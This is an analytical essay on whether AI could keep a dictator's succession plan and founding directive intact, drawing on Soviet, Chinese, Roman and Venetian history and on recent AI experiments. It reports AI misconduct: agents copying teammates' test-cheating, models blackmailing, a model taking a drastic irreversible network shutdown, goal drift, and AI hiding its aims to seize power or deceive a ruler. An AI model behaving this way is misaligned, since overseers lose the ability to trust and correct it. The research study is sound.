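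A founder could instead divide control among several people. Suppose five officials hold keys, and any three of them can together change the AI's instructions. Three plotters can then take over, and three absent or stubborn officials can prevent any change. If the rule requires all five keys, a plot needs all five officials, but a single refusal or sudden death prevents any change. In general, with *n* keys of which *k* are required, it takes *k* people to seize control and *n* − *k* + 1 to block a change. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising the number needed to seize control lowers the number needed to block a change. The officials will also die, leaving the regime with five successions to manage, each of which could shift the balance of power among the keyholders.

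Forethought similarly recommends that democratic governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. This advice is meant to spread power, so a dictator who followed it would rebuild the coalition of supporters that AI was supposed to replace.

He could also follow MacAskill's proposal and have the AI enforce a constitution that no living person can change. This is the most complete answer to the argument because it would remove the prize, but it would also remove any means of correcting a mistake in the constitution or in the AI's training. To replace its AI with a newer system, a regime would need either people or the old AI to build and approve the new one, and any people given that job would hold the most important office in the state.

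### Disputes over what the founder meant

Rivals to succeed a founder can also use his instructions against each other. In December 1922 and January 1923, after a series of strokes, Lenin tried to influence his succession by dictating notes to the next party congress, which people later called his Testament. He warned that a quarrel between Stalin and Trotsky could split the party, criticized both of them and four other leading figures, and named no successor. In a postscript he suggested removing Stalin as General Secretary.

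Lenin died in January 1924, and that May his widow gave the notes to the party's leaders. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who feared Trotsky more than they feared Stalin, argued that Lenin's worries about Stalin had proved groundless, and Stalin kept his post. Delegates to the congress heard the notes in closed meetings, but the party did not openly publish the full text until 1956.

All the contenders still claimed to be Lenin's true followers. In 1926 Stalin published *On the Problems of Leninism*, an attack on Zinoviev presented as an account of Lenin's teachings. When the opposition brought up the Testament in 1927, Stalin quoted the postscript himself. He admitted that he was rude to people who tried to split the party, and pointed out that Lenin had criticized his rudeness but no political mistake.

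Lenin's advice about Stalin was clear enough that better interpretation would not have helped. It failed because the people who had to act on it preferred not to, and Lenin was no longer there to make them. It was less clear whom he would have wanted as his successor, because he criticised six colleagues and recommended none of them.

In China the dispute was about how far a dead leader's instructions still applied. Hua Guofeng's claim to succeed Mao rested largely on a note Mao reportedly wrote to him on 30 April 1976, which read "With you in charge, I'm at ease". The note mentioned no office, and people have argued ever since about whether it was genuine. On 7 February 1977, five months after Mao's death, the main party newspapers printed an editorial promising to uphold whatever policy decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. The Chinese called this the "two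 whatevers".

The slogan protected Hua, whom Mao had chosen, and threatened Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed. Deng objected that people should take Mao's thought as a whole and not apply each of his remarks to every situation. In May 1978 his allies published an article in which they argued that practice is the only test of truth. They too cited Mao, defending the article with his slogan "seek truth from facts". Deng had already won by June 1981, when the party settled the matter with a resolution on its history in which it called Mao's achievements primary and his errors secondary.

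If Torigian is right that Hua wanted reform too, he and Deng disagreed less about what China should do than about who had the authority to speak for Mao. Preserving Mao's directive would not have prevented that quarrel, because the two men were using the directive against each other.

MacAskill answers that a regime with AI could reload the original system and ask it. This would have helped in China, where an AI that knew Mao's mind well could have told the party whether Mao's note made Hua his successor. Nobody could have invented a different version of Mao's views to contradict it. The method should work well wherever people honestly want to know what the founder would have said.

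Consulting a copy of the founder's mind works less well if he changed his views, as Mao did about Deng. A copy of Mao's mind from 1975 and one from a year later would have given opposite answers about Deng, so rivals would have had a reason to fight over which copy was authentic. A careful founder could prevent this by choosing one version in advance, but he would have to know when his views were final.

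A founding group has the further difficulty that its members may disagree about what their own rules mean, as MacAskill's comparison with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton shows. In 1791, less than four years after both men had signed the US Constitution, Madison told Congress that it did not permit a national bank, and Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did. In 1816 Madison, as president, signed a law creating another national bank. The two ghosts would have disagreed, and Madison's answer would have depended on whether his ghost held his views of 1791 or of 1816. An AI trained on one agreed text could give a single answer, but only because its makers had already decided whose reading to build in. Founders who expected to lose by that decision would fight over the training.

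Asking the original AI also wouldn't make people follow an answer they dislike. China's surviving elite would hardly have revived the Cultural Revolution because an AI told them Mao wanted it. The AI would need power of its own to make them obey.

### A new kind of subordinate

In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, Harari argues that such a powerful AI would itself threaten the ruler. He grants that AI helps dictators in some ways. The Soviet Union tried to bring all information to one centre, where human officials could not process it, and AI might make such a system work better than a decentralised one. But he says the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their subordinates. Subordinates could overthrow Roman emperors and Soviet premiers or turn them into puppets, while democratic revolutions did not bring them down. An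 autocrat who gives AI too much power might likewise become its puppet.

The Roman emperor Tiberius came close to this. In AD 26 he left Rome and later settled on Capri, leaving Sejanus, the commander of the palace guard, to manage affairs in Rome. Sejanus controlled much of what the emperor heard and used that control to destroy members of the imperial family who stood in his way. In 31 Tiberius turned against him. He secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a long letter that ended by denouncing Sejanus, who was executed the day it was read.

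Tiberius could do this because he had Macro to turn to. A ruler who had handed his intelligence service, army and correspondence to a single AI system might have nobody to turn to, and might never receive a warning.

Replacing people with AI could therefore leave a ruler with fewer but much more powerful subordinates. Harari writes that the Securitate, Nicolae Ceaușescu's secret police in Romania, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height, and that AI could do their work. A single system that did all of it could deceive Ceaușescu about everything, whereas each informer knew only a little and could deceive him about very little.

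Harari thinks autocracies are more exposed to this danger than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still meet opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship it would have to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". In a transcript in archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he calls this kind of takeover far more likely than a robot rebellion. He thinks the only remaining obstacle is that leaders do not yet trust the algorithm enough.

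Paranoia may be a better defence than he allows. Stalin distrusted nearly everybody, and a ruler like him might distrust a machine even more. An AI that could guarantee such a ruler's succession plan could also remove him, but if he refuses to rely on AI, he has to go on relying on people, with the old risks of succession.

The main reply to Harari is that subordinates are dangerous because they want something for themselves, as Sejanus wanted to rule. An AI that wanted only to carry out its ruler's directive would have no such motive, however much power it had. Finnveden and colleagues assume an AI of that kind. Harari's argument is therefore about AI whose aims the ruler has failed to control or cannot check, which is a serious possibility. Forethought describes a coup that succeeds with the help of AI systems that hide their real aims and then take power from the plotter.

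A ruler could also keep several AI systems from different makers and have them watch one another, as dictators have long done with rival security services. Tiberius's escape suggests this is sensible. The arrangement would fail if the systems shared a flaw or learned to cooperate, and it would give the makers power over the ruler.

### A ruler who never dies

Tullock's case for a young heir, which Kokkonen and Sundell tested on European monarchies, depends on the heir expecting the ruler to die. If the ruler never died, there would be no succession to fight over, but the heir could no longer expect to inherit by waiting. Extending Tullock's argument to an ageless ruler in this way is an inference, though a short one.

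Suppose a new treatment lengthens the life of the 60-year-old ruler in the earlier example of the heir and the brother, while his two possible heirs still die at 75.

| Ruler dies at | Heir of 30: reign if he waits | Heir of 30: coup pays if chance exceeds | Brother of 57: reign if he waits | Brother of 57: coup pays if chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 30 years | 67% | 3 years | 17% |
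| 90 | 15 years | 33% | none | 0% |
| 105 or later | none | 0% | none | 0% |

Even a limited extension of the ruler's life can create the problem. If the ruler lives 3 years longer than expected, his brother has nothing left to wait for, and 30 extra years do the same to a young heir. A successor who gains nothing by waiting has reason to try a coup with any chance of success. The age gap that made sons safer than brothers then no longer protects the ruler.

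The result is less extreme if heirs value their lives as well as the throne. Suppose a year as a prince is worth half a year as ruler. If the ruler will die at 75, the 30-year-old heir should attempt a coup only if his chance of success is above 83%. If the ruler will outlive him, the threshold falls to 50%. The longer-lived ruler makes a coup much more tempting, but an heir who lives comfortably would still not attempt a hopeless one.

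It also matters whether the heir ages. Suppose nobody does, and the ruler and the heir each have a one in 1,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. The heir has an even chance of outliving the ruler, and if he does, he can expect as long a reign as he would have had by taking power at the start. If he again cares only about ruling, he should attempt a coup when his chance of success is above one half. This makes the brother more patient than he was in the original example, because waiting no longer shortens the reign he can expect. But the calculation assumes that he doesn't mind waiting about 500 years. If he values each year 1% less than the one before, a coup is worthwhile at any chance of success above about one in twelve.

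An ageless ruler's promises to his supporters would remain credible, so they would have less reason to look for a replacement than a mortal ruler's supporters do. Agelessness could therefore ease the coordination problem, but it could also make the crown-prince problem worse.

The ruler's obvious course is to have no heir, and if his army consists of loyal AI, an ambitious deputy may have almost no chance of success anyway. This is probably enough to keep him safe from most plots, but it leaves his regime badly prepared for an accident or an assassination. After three centuries under one man, nobody would have any experience of choosing a successor, and the elite would have no heir to rally around.

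### Hanson's objection

An undying ruler could also change his mind or lose to a rival. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects that immortality in general is far from enough to produce either stable values or a takeover of the world.

A world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Hanson observes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. He also says that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal but often change their values, and that people change theirs within one lifetime. Software, he says, lasts indefinitely, but its values often change and it "consistently rots".

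These comparisons are not equally good. Firms and nations outlive their members, so much of the change in their values may come from one generation replacing another, which AI is supposed to prevent. Software usually rots because the systems around it change, while a stored copy stays the same. Hanson's strongest example is the individual person, who keeps the same body and memories but still ends up wanting different things, as Mao's treatment of Deng illustrates.

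Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument needs a power that first keeps its values stable and then imposes them everywhere. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate is "foom", in which a single AI improves so fast that it soon exceeds the abilities of all humanity combined. The idea is associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Hanson doubts that foom will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, but this would probably not matter to a dictator.

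In the passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill relies on the accurate copying of software and the disappearance of rival value systems as well as on immortality, and he says that the change need not be sudden or the work of a single AI. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published three years later, explains more of how it could happen. Reloading the original AI is meant to deal with changing values. To explain the takeover, MacAskill argues that progress in AI could speed itself up so much that a country with a small lead soon gains a decisive one. He also describes routes that need no takeover. Two countries could build their military and police AI to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what the other had built. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power kept what it held indefinitely.

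The writer Holden Karnofsky takes a position between the two in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a response to an earlier criticism on Hanson's blog. He thinks technology could remove most of the causes that have kept societies changing, including the death of powerful people, since "a lot changes in the handoff" to their children or allies. He thinks competition between societies is much harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home can still face attack from abroad. That competition might end if one power pulled far ahead or if the great powers divided up territory and kept to the agreement, but he is far from confident about any of this.

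Hanson's objection is strongest where rivals remain. A single authority over the world's AI would remove many of them, which is why he distrusts MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill wants humanity to postpone irreversible choices, perhaps for centuries, while people work out which values are best, and he would accept some limits on competition between countries to make that possible. Hanson replies that any body strong enough to enforce such a pause could make its own values permanent, and that MacAskill does not consider this risk.

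## Whether AI systems can keep a founder's directives over time

Hanson thinks software rots, while MacAskill's argument relies on copying it exactly. Both are partly right, because keeping a directive involves three tasks. A regime has to store it without error, apply it to cases the founder never considered, and pass it on whenever a newer AI system takes over the work. Engineers can already store data almost perfectly. Most of the evidence on the other two tasks comes from recent experiments on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

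### Storing a directive without error

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers, so a regime can store one like any other data. The simplest protection against errors is to keep three copies and use the majority value for each bit (a zero or one), but this triples the storage. Error-correcting codes need less. For example, 100 bits can be arranged in ten rows of ten, with a check bit for each row and column that records whether its number of ones is odd or even. If one of the 100 bits later flips, one row and one column no longer match their check bits, and the error is where they cross. The 20 check bits add only 20% to the storage.

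The simple version fails if several bits in the square flip at once, but better codes can handle this. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a theorem that, under some assumptions, a modest, fixed proportion of extra storage can make the risk of error in a long message arbitrarily small.

The computer that runs the AI also has to calculate correctly. Engineers can split a computation into parts, run each part several times on different hardware, and pass the most common result to the next part. The extra hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a computation of a trillion steps needs only about twice as much per step as one of a million. Engineers rarely use this method because ordinary hardware is already very reliable.

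Copies at separate sites protect the data from local disasters, but only for as long as the regime replaces any that are lost. Suppose a regime has copies at five sites, and each site has a 1% chance of destruction in any year. If nobody replaces lost copies, the chance that at least one survives for 1,000 years is about 1 in 4,600. If the regime replaces them by the end of each year, it loses the data only if all five sites are destroyed in the same year, and the chance of that happening within 1,000 years is about 1 in 10 million.

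### Covering cases the founder did not foresee

A founder can leave detailed rules, or general aims with the reasons behind them. The AI company Anthropic faced this choice when it wrote what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic argues that firm rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions and mostly explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways.

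The company's experiments support this choice. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes tests in which a model could do something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. Training a model on examples of good conduct in very similar situations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Including the ethical reasoning behind the conduct reduced the rate to 3%. Examples in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much material, although they looked nothing like the tests.

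In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that started with better training of this kind also still behaved better than the others after a later stage of reinforcement learning. A founder would need that result to hold generally, because later training could otherwise erase the directive.

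Outside tests suggest that models are getting better at following the documents their makers write to guide them. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's similar Model Spec into 197. An AI auditor then put models under pressure in long conversations. The share of tests with violations fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's constitution, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 on the Model Spec.

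The researchers could not tell whether the models improved because they were trained on the documents, because their training was better in general, or because they recognised that they were being tested. In the last case, a founder could take little comfort from the improvement, because good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

The figures also depend heavily on the method. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found that GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the hard constraints that applied to it in OpenAI's document, while two Claude models failed 0.0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's. These rates are partly a result of leaving out 88 rules, mostly from the two companies' documents, because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and models obey rules of that kind most reliably. When three AI judges scored the same answers, the ranking of the models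 stayed the same, but a single model's score could vary by as much as 22 points out of 100. Such tests are therefore better for comparing how closely two systems follow a directive than for establishing that either follows it closely enough.

Many of the remaining failures occur when the model has to weigh one instruction against another. For example, a company may tell a model to pose as a human employee, and a customer may then sincerely ask whether it is human. In other failures, the model invents figures or takes drastic, irreversible actions. In one simulated case, Claude Opus 4.6 was monitoring a company's network at night and mistook a routine backup for an attack. When nobody answered its messages for three minutes, it cut off 2,400 clients. It was trying to protect the company, but it judged the situation badly.

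An AI that fails 2% of the time in tests designed to provoke failure would fail much less often in everyday work. But if a government's AI made ten million decisions a day, and one in 10,000 was as hard as these tests, it would violate its directive about 20 times a day.

### Voting among copies

A regime could reduce such mistakes by asking several copies of its AI and following the majority. Suppose each copy decides wrongly 1% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the chance is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000. If every error instead comes from a flaw that all five share, they err together, and the majority is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single copy.

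Most real cases lie in between. The table's last column combines the independent errors with a flaw that misleads every copy on one question in 1,000.

| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with the shared flaw added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 770 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared flaw, nine copies are hardly better than five. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) shows that *N* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* count as only *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.3, eight voters count as about 2.6. As *N* grows, the total approaches 1/*ρ*, so even a million voters with that correlation would count as only about 3.3.

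Today's models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more errors if they are more accurate, come from the same developer or use the same underlying design. Copies of one AI have the same training, so they probably share even more errors.

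Voting can still work extremely well on the right kind of task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong will fail after about 100 on average. The system treated each move as a separate question and kept asking until one answer was a fixed number of votes ahead. It also discarded badly formatted answers, which are a sign of faulty reasoning, and it solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

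Their formula shows how requiring a slightly larger lead can make such a long task possible. If a model is right with probability *p* and has only one wrong answer to choose from, the right answer wins by *k* votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). For a model that is right 99% of the time, a required lead of three votes gives about one error in a million moves. That leaves a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, which a required lead of four raises to 99%.

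Voting depends on the right answer being more likely than any wrong one. This is probably true of much routine administration, such as checking whether a payment follows a rule. It is less certain when the question is what a dead founder would have thought of a new technology. Suppose the AI has slightly misunderstood him and gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. If an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the right one would win only 16% of the time, so voting would make the misunderstanding more harmful. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose voting as a remedy for drift that is effectively random, and rely on testing and supervision for other drift.

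### Drift during long tasks

Voting also works best if the copies do not influence one another and still have the aims they started with. Goal drift is an AI agent's tendency to depart from its assigned objective as it works. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents for goal drift in a simulated stock-trading job. All of the agents tended to drift more over long periods and under pressure to pursue another goal. One cause seemed to be that agents increasingly repeated patterns from their past actions as the record of those actions grew.

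Newer models did much better in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profit while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to reduce emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal, apart from minor fluctuations.

In a further test, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal when they worked from the start, but now they adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the tests. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, many successors recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the shares their predecessor had wrongly kept, even though their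 instructions covered the whole budget.

This resembles a new official who accepts the founder's policy but leaves the previous official's departures from it in place. The results come from ten runs per experiment with models that developers have since replaced, and a similar test in a simulated emergency room produced a different pattern. Still, the results show that a model can follow a goal well when working alone, yet stray from it when continuing another system's work.

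An AI's teammates can also influence whether it follows its instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. They had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, and when they saw only honest work, 4% did. But when they saw that a teammate had cheated and that an automatic check had accepted the result, 94% cheated.

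An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still broke the rule. In networks of 256, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Every agent in these experiments ran on a released model whose stored numbers did not change, and every agent had the rule in its instructions, so error correction would have made no difference. The results are also a problem for voting, because copies that have read each other's work no longer err independently. A regime that let copies discuss hard questions, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, would be wise to record each copy's answer before the discussion.

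More encouragingly, Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. With only 84 cases, its true rate of cheating could be as high as about 3.5%, which is still far below 94%. About 80% of the agents in the experiments ran on a single OpenAI model, so the headline figure mostly describes that model.

The habit of cheating was also easy to break. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This supports resetting AI workers frequently. In Menon and colleagues' study, by contrast, successor agents received their predecessor's whole record and often continued its drift. A regime may therefore do better to hand over short notes than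 full files, as long as the new system can do its job with them.

Honest agents could stop the cheating from spreading if they warned their teammates early enough. When one teammate had cheated and nobody had yet accepted the result, 61 of 80 agents followed its example. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In a regime run by AI, a violation that the authorities let stand might also become a precedent. However, Vaid's tasks were all programming problems, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody knows whether agents would copy a violation of their central aims as readily as they copied a shortcut in a test.

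Even if no single system drifts much, a large group can end up with the wrong mix of values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which AI models played people with values taken from a survey. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o and 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model, changed their values during the conversations. Yet the overall mix of values did not match the one the researchers intended. A regime that checked each system only for changes since its first day would miss this distortion.

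### Replacing one AI system with another

Sooner or later, a better AI system becomes available, and replacing the old one is itself a succession. An authority that refuses upgrades falls behind any state or company that accepts them, unless it can stop everyone else from using better AI. If it does upgrade, it has to check each time that its aims carry over to the new system.

AI systems could be replaced much more often than human leaders. Menon and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a paper from March 2026, and by November Vaid was testing Claude Opus 5.5. If an authority replaces its AI once a year and each replacement has a 99% chance of keeping the founder's directive, the directive has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. If human leaders each ruled for 16 years and had a 90% chance of keeping the directive, it would have a 53% chance of surviving the six handovers in that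 time. The AI systems would need to be about 99.9% reliable at each replacement to give the directive a 90% chance of lasting the century.

This calculation assumes that a lost directive never returns. An authority could reload its original AI and compare every new system with it, not just with the system's immediate predecessor, so small changes need not accumulate. A bad replacement could also be temporary if it does not control the next check. But the comparison will become harder for the original AI as its successors become more capable and work on problems that arose after the original was trained.

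An authority also cannot assume that a new AI model will resemble the one it replaces, even if both come from the same family. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), on fairness audits of commercial models, points out that a successor takes over the original's role in an organisation, but evidence from auditing the original does not carry over. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that values shifted across successive releases in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and became more uniform within each family. The direction of the shift depended partly on how developers trained the models to behave, so developers can influence what a new model values.

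Developers can sometimes make a successor more faithful than its predecessor. For example, researchers tested old and new Claude models against the same document, and the violation rate fell from 15.0% to 2.0%. A human dynasty has no comparable way to train each heir to follow the founder's wishes more closely than the previous one did.

### Traits that pass from one model to the next

Developers increasingly train new models partly on text that older ones produced, which can pass on the older models' traits even if nobody intends it. Earlier researchers had a model with a particular preference, such as a fondness for cats, write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists sometimes acquired the same preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the second model may also pick up related traits.

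Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed such a trait through ten generations. They trained a model to prefer owls and had it continue number sequences. They kept only the answers that contained no words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process with each new model. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls, while the model trained to prefer them always did. Its immediate successors mentioned owls 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation did so 21.1% of the time.

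A founder faces two risks. An unwanted trait might pass to the next model even though nobody could see it in the training data, and a directive passed on only by imitation might fade. The trait in the experiment faded more slowly with each generation, but ten generations were too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear.

The trait was also easy to miss. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions that the models had seen in training, the tenth generation of models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements inside the models still showed traces of the training. A founder's successors would therefore need to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The researchers knew which trait to look for and had the first models for comparison, but someone checking for an unknown flaw would have neither advantage.

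The effect may matter little for real upgrades. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small part added to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model, and usually weakened or vanished when the opening instructions changed. Vo and colleagues used LoRA and started every generation from the same original model. But a real replacement would often start from a new model, and earlier attempts to pass traits through numbers between different models mostly failed.

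Models can also pass on traits through ordinary text. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, then trained each new generation on text from the previous one. The traits mostly faded or stayed the same, though with enough data, one trait lasted for at least 20 generations. In the experiments with free-form documents, a trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 runs, and where traits grew, the models usually became less coherent.

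Traits grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers. When they restarted from the original model for each generation, the traits mostly stopped growing. An authority could use this as a safeguard by building each new system from a fixed starting point. But the main reason to upgrade is to get the benefits of a new underlying model, and that would mean giving up the safeguard.

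Newer models have resisted pressure better and followed written directives more closely, so later ones may well keep their aims better than the systems in these experiments did. But every successful replacement so far has depended on people. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution, chose the training material and decided which models to release, and they can revise the document when it works badly. A founder who wanted his directive to last unchanged would have to give this work to AI systems, and he could not rely on an older model to catch a newer one's mistakes if both had the same blind spots. Anthropic says its audits cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

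## Whether a regime could do without the people who decide successions

An AI with a perfect record of the wishes of a regime's founder could still name a successor whom nobody obeyed. A new leader rules only if officials, soldiers and rivals accept him, and a clear succession rule does not guarantee that they will. When Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, died in February 2005 after 38 years in power, the constitution made the speaker of parliament acting president. The speaker was abroad and could not return because the army closed the borders. The army proclaimed Eyadéma's son Faure president instead. A day later parliament dismissed the speaker and rewrote the constitution to fit what the army had done. Everyone knew what the old text meant, so an AI to interpret it would not have changed the outcome.

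AI might still help if it made the people who decide successions more willing to accept the chosen successor. Failing that, it might do their jobs, so that their acceptance no longer mattered.

### Written rules of succession

Written rules seem to help on average. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators faced fewer coup attempts if their regimes had established rules for leadership succession. They think ambitious officials who can expect to rise under the rules have more to gain from waiting than from plotting, and that once enough officials prefer to wait, a plotter struggles to find partners.

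The causation may run backwards, because a dictator who already feels safe can risk adopting a succession rule. Frantz and Stein tried to address this with instrumental variables. This method relies on a factor that makes a regime more likely to have a succession rule but affects coups only through that rule. If coups are rarer where the factor is present, the rule is probably responsible. Nobody can fully test the assumption that the factor has no other effect on coups, so the result depends on how plausible that assumption is.

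In *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), the political scientist Anne Meng asked what such a rule has to contain. Using her own data on the constitutions of African autocracies, she found that regimes were more likely to change leaders peacefully if the constitution named the vice president as successor. A vice president controls money and other resources, which discourages other factions from challenging him. Naming someone without a power base did not help. In her book *Constraining Dictatorship*, which uses data from 46 sub-Saharan African countries between 1960 and 2010, Meng found that term limits matter much less than succession rules.

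Togo fits this pattern, since the speaker had no soldiers. Kenya also fits it, but there the legal successor had a powerful ally. In 1976 politicians close to President Jomo Kenyatta campaigned to stop the vice president, Daniel arap Moi, from taking over automatically if Kenyatta died. The attorney general, an ally of Moi, silenced them by reminding them that imagining the president's death was a crime. Kenyatta died in August 1978, and Moi took over under the unchanged rule and stayed in power for 24 years.

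Meng's data on successions worldwide from 1946 to 2015 led her to doubt two of the usual remedies for succession crises. According to *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, a summary by Moscow's New Economic School of a talk she gave there, hereditary successions are extremely rare in modern dictatorships, and having a ruling party does not strongly predict a peaceful handover.

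In a working paper, Sharman disputes the causal claim behind most of this research. He argues that autocrats name a successor only once the threat of a coup is already low, because until then the successor might use the position to overthrow them. On this view, naming a successor is mainly a sign that the ruler is secure, and also a reward for an ally. Frantz and Stein use instrumental variables to address this objection, so resolving the dispute depends on how good their instruments are.

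If Sharman is right, a ruler with a restless army would gain little from a better succession rule, even if an AI drafted and certified it. If Meng is right, the ruler must still choose between an heir too weak for others to respect and one who may be strong enough to remove him. An AI army could spare him this choice, but only by letting him do without the elite's acceptance, and it would require machines that can do the work of soldiers.

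### Lots and the golden urn

Rivals may accept a choice more readily if none of them could have steered it. Venice elected its doge, the head of state, on this principle from 1268 until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. The Great Council, the assembly of the leading families, drew 30 of its members by lot, then cut them to 9 by another lot. The 9 elected 40 people, who were cut by lot to 12. The 12 elected 25, who were cut by lot to 9. Those 9 elected 45, who were cut by lot to 11. The 11 elected 41 people, who elected the doge by at least 25 votes. An official picked a boy off the street to draw the lots.

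The first nine electors, drawn by lot, needed seven votes for each of the 40 people they chose. If one faction held 60% of a large council and everybody voted with his faction, it would have only a 23% chance of getting at least seven of the nine places. So even a clear majority usually had to bargain with its opponents at the first step, and nobody could know beforehand whom to bribe.

The procedure did not end every struggle for power. Nobles rose against a sitting doge in 1310, and in 1355 the Venetians beheaded another, Marino Faliero, for plotting to make himself a real prince. But the republic never fought a civil war over who should be the next doge, partly because the oath each doge had to swear left him with so little power that a family could accept losing the election. A lottery does not remove the danger of losing in a dictatorship, where a general who loses the contest for power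 may also lose his life.

In 1793 China's Qianlong emperor imposed a lottery for choosing Tibet's highest lamas. Tibetan Buddhists believe that these lamas, including the Dalai Lama, are reborn as children whom a search party can recognise. The emperor suspected that powerful families were bribing the oracles who guided the search, so he sent a golden urn to Lhasa and ordered the Tibetans to draw the next child's name from it in front of his representative. The Tibetans sometimes obtained exemptions, as in 1808 and 1877, and the urn never had the religious authority of the search.

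The drawback of the urn became clear in 1995. That May the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, as the new Panchen Lama, Tibet's second most important religious figure. The Chinese authorities took the boy away, and he has not appeared in public since. In November they held a drawing from the urn, which selected a different boy. Arjia Rinpoche, a senior lama who was there and later fled the country, said an official told him they had padded one of the lots with cotton so it would stand higher than the others. Many Tibetans have never accepted the result.

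The Venetian lottery and the Tibetan urn were both simple enough for a child to operate. The lottery worked because every faction could watch the draw and none owned the balls. In Tibet, a government that cared about the result owned the urn and chose the names that went into it.

### An AI as selector

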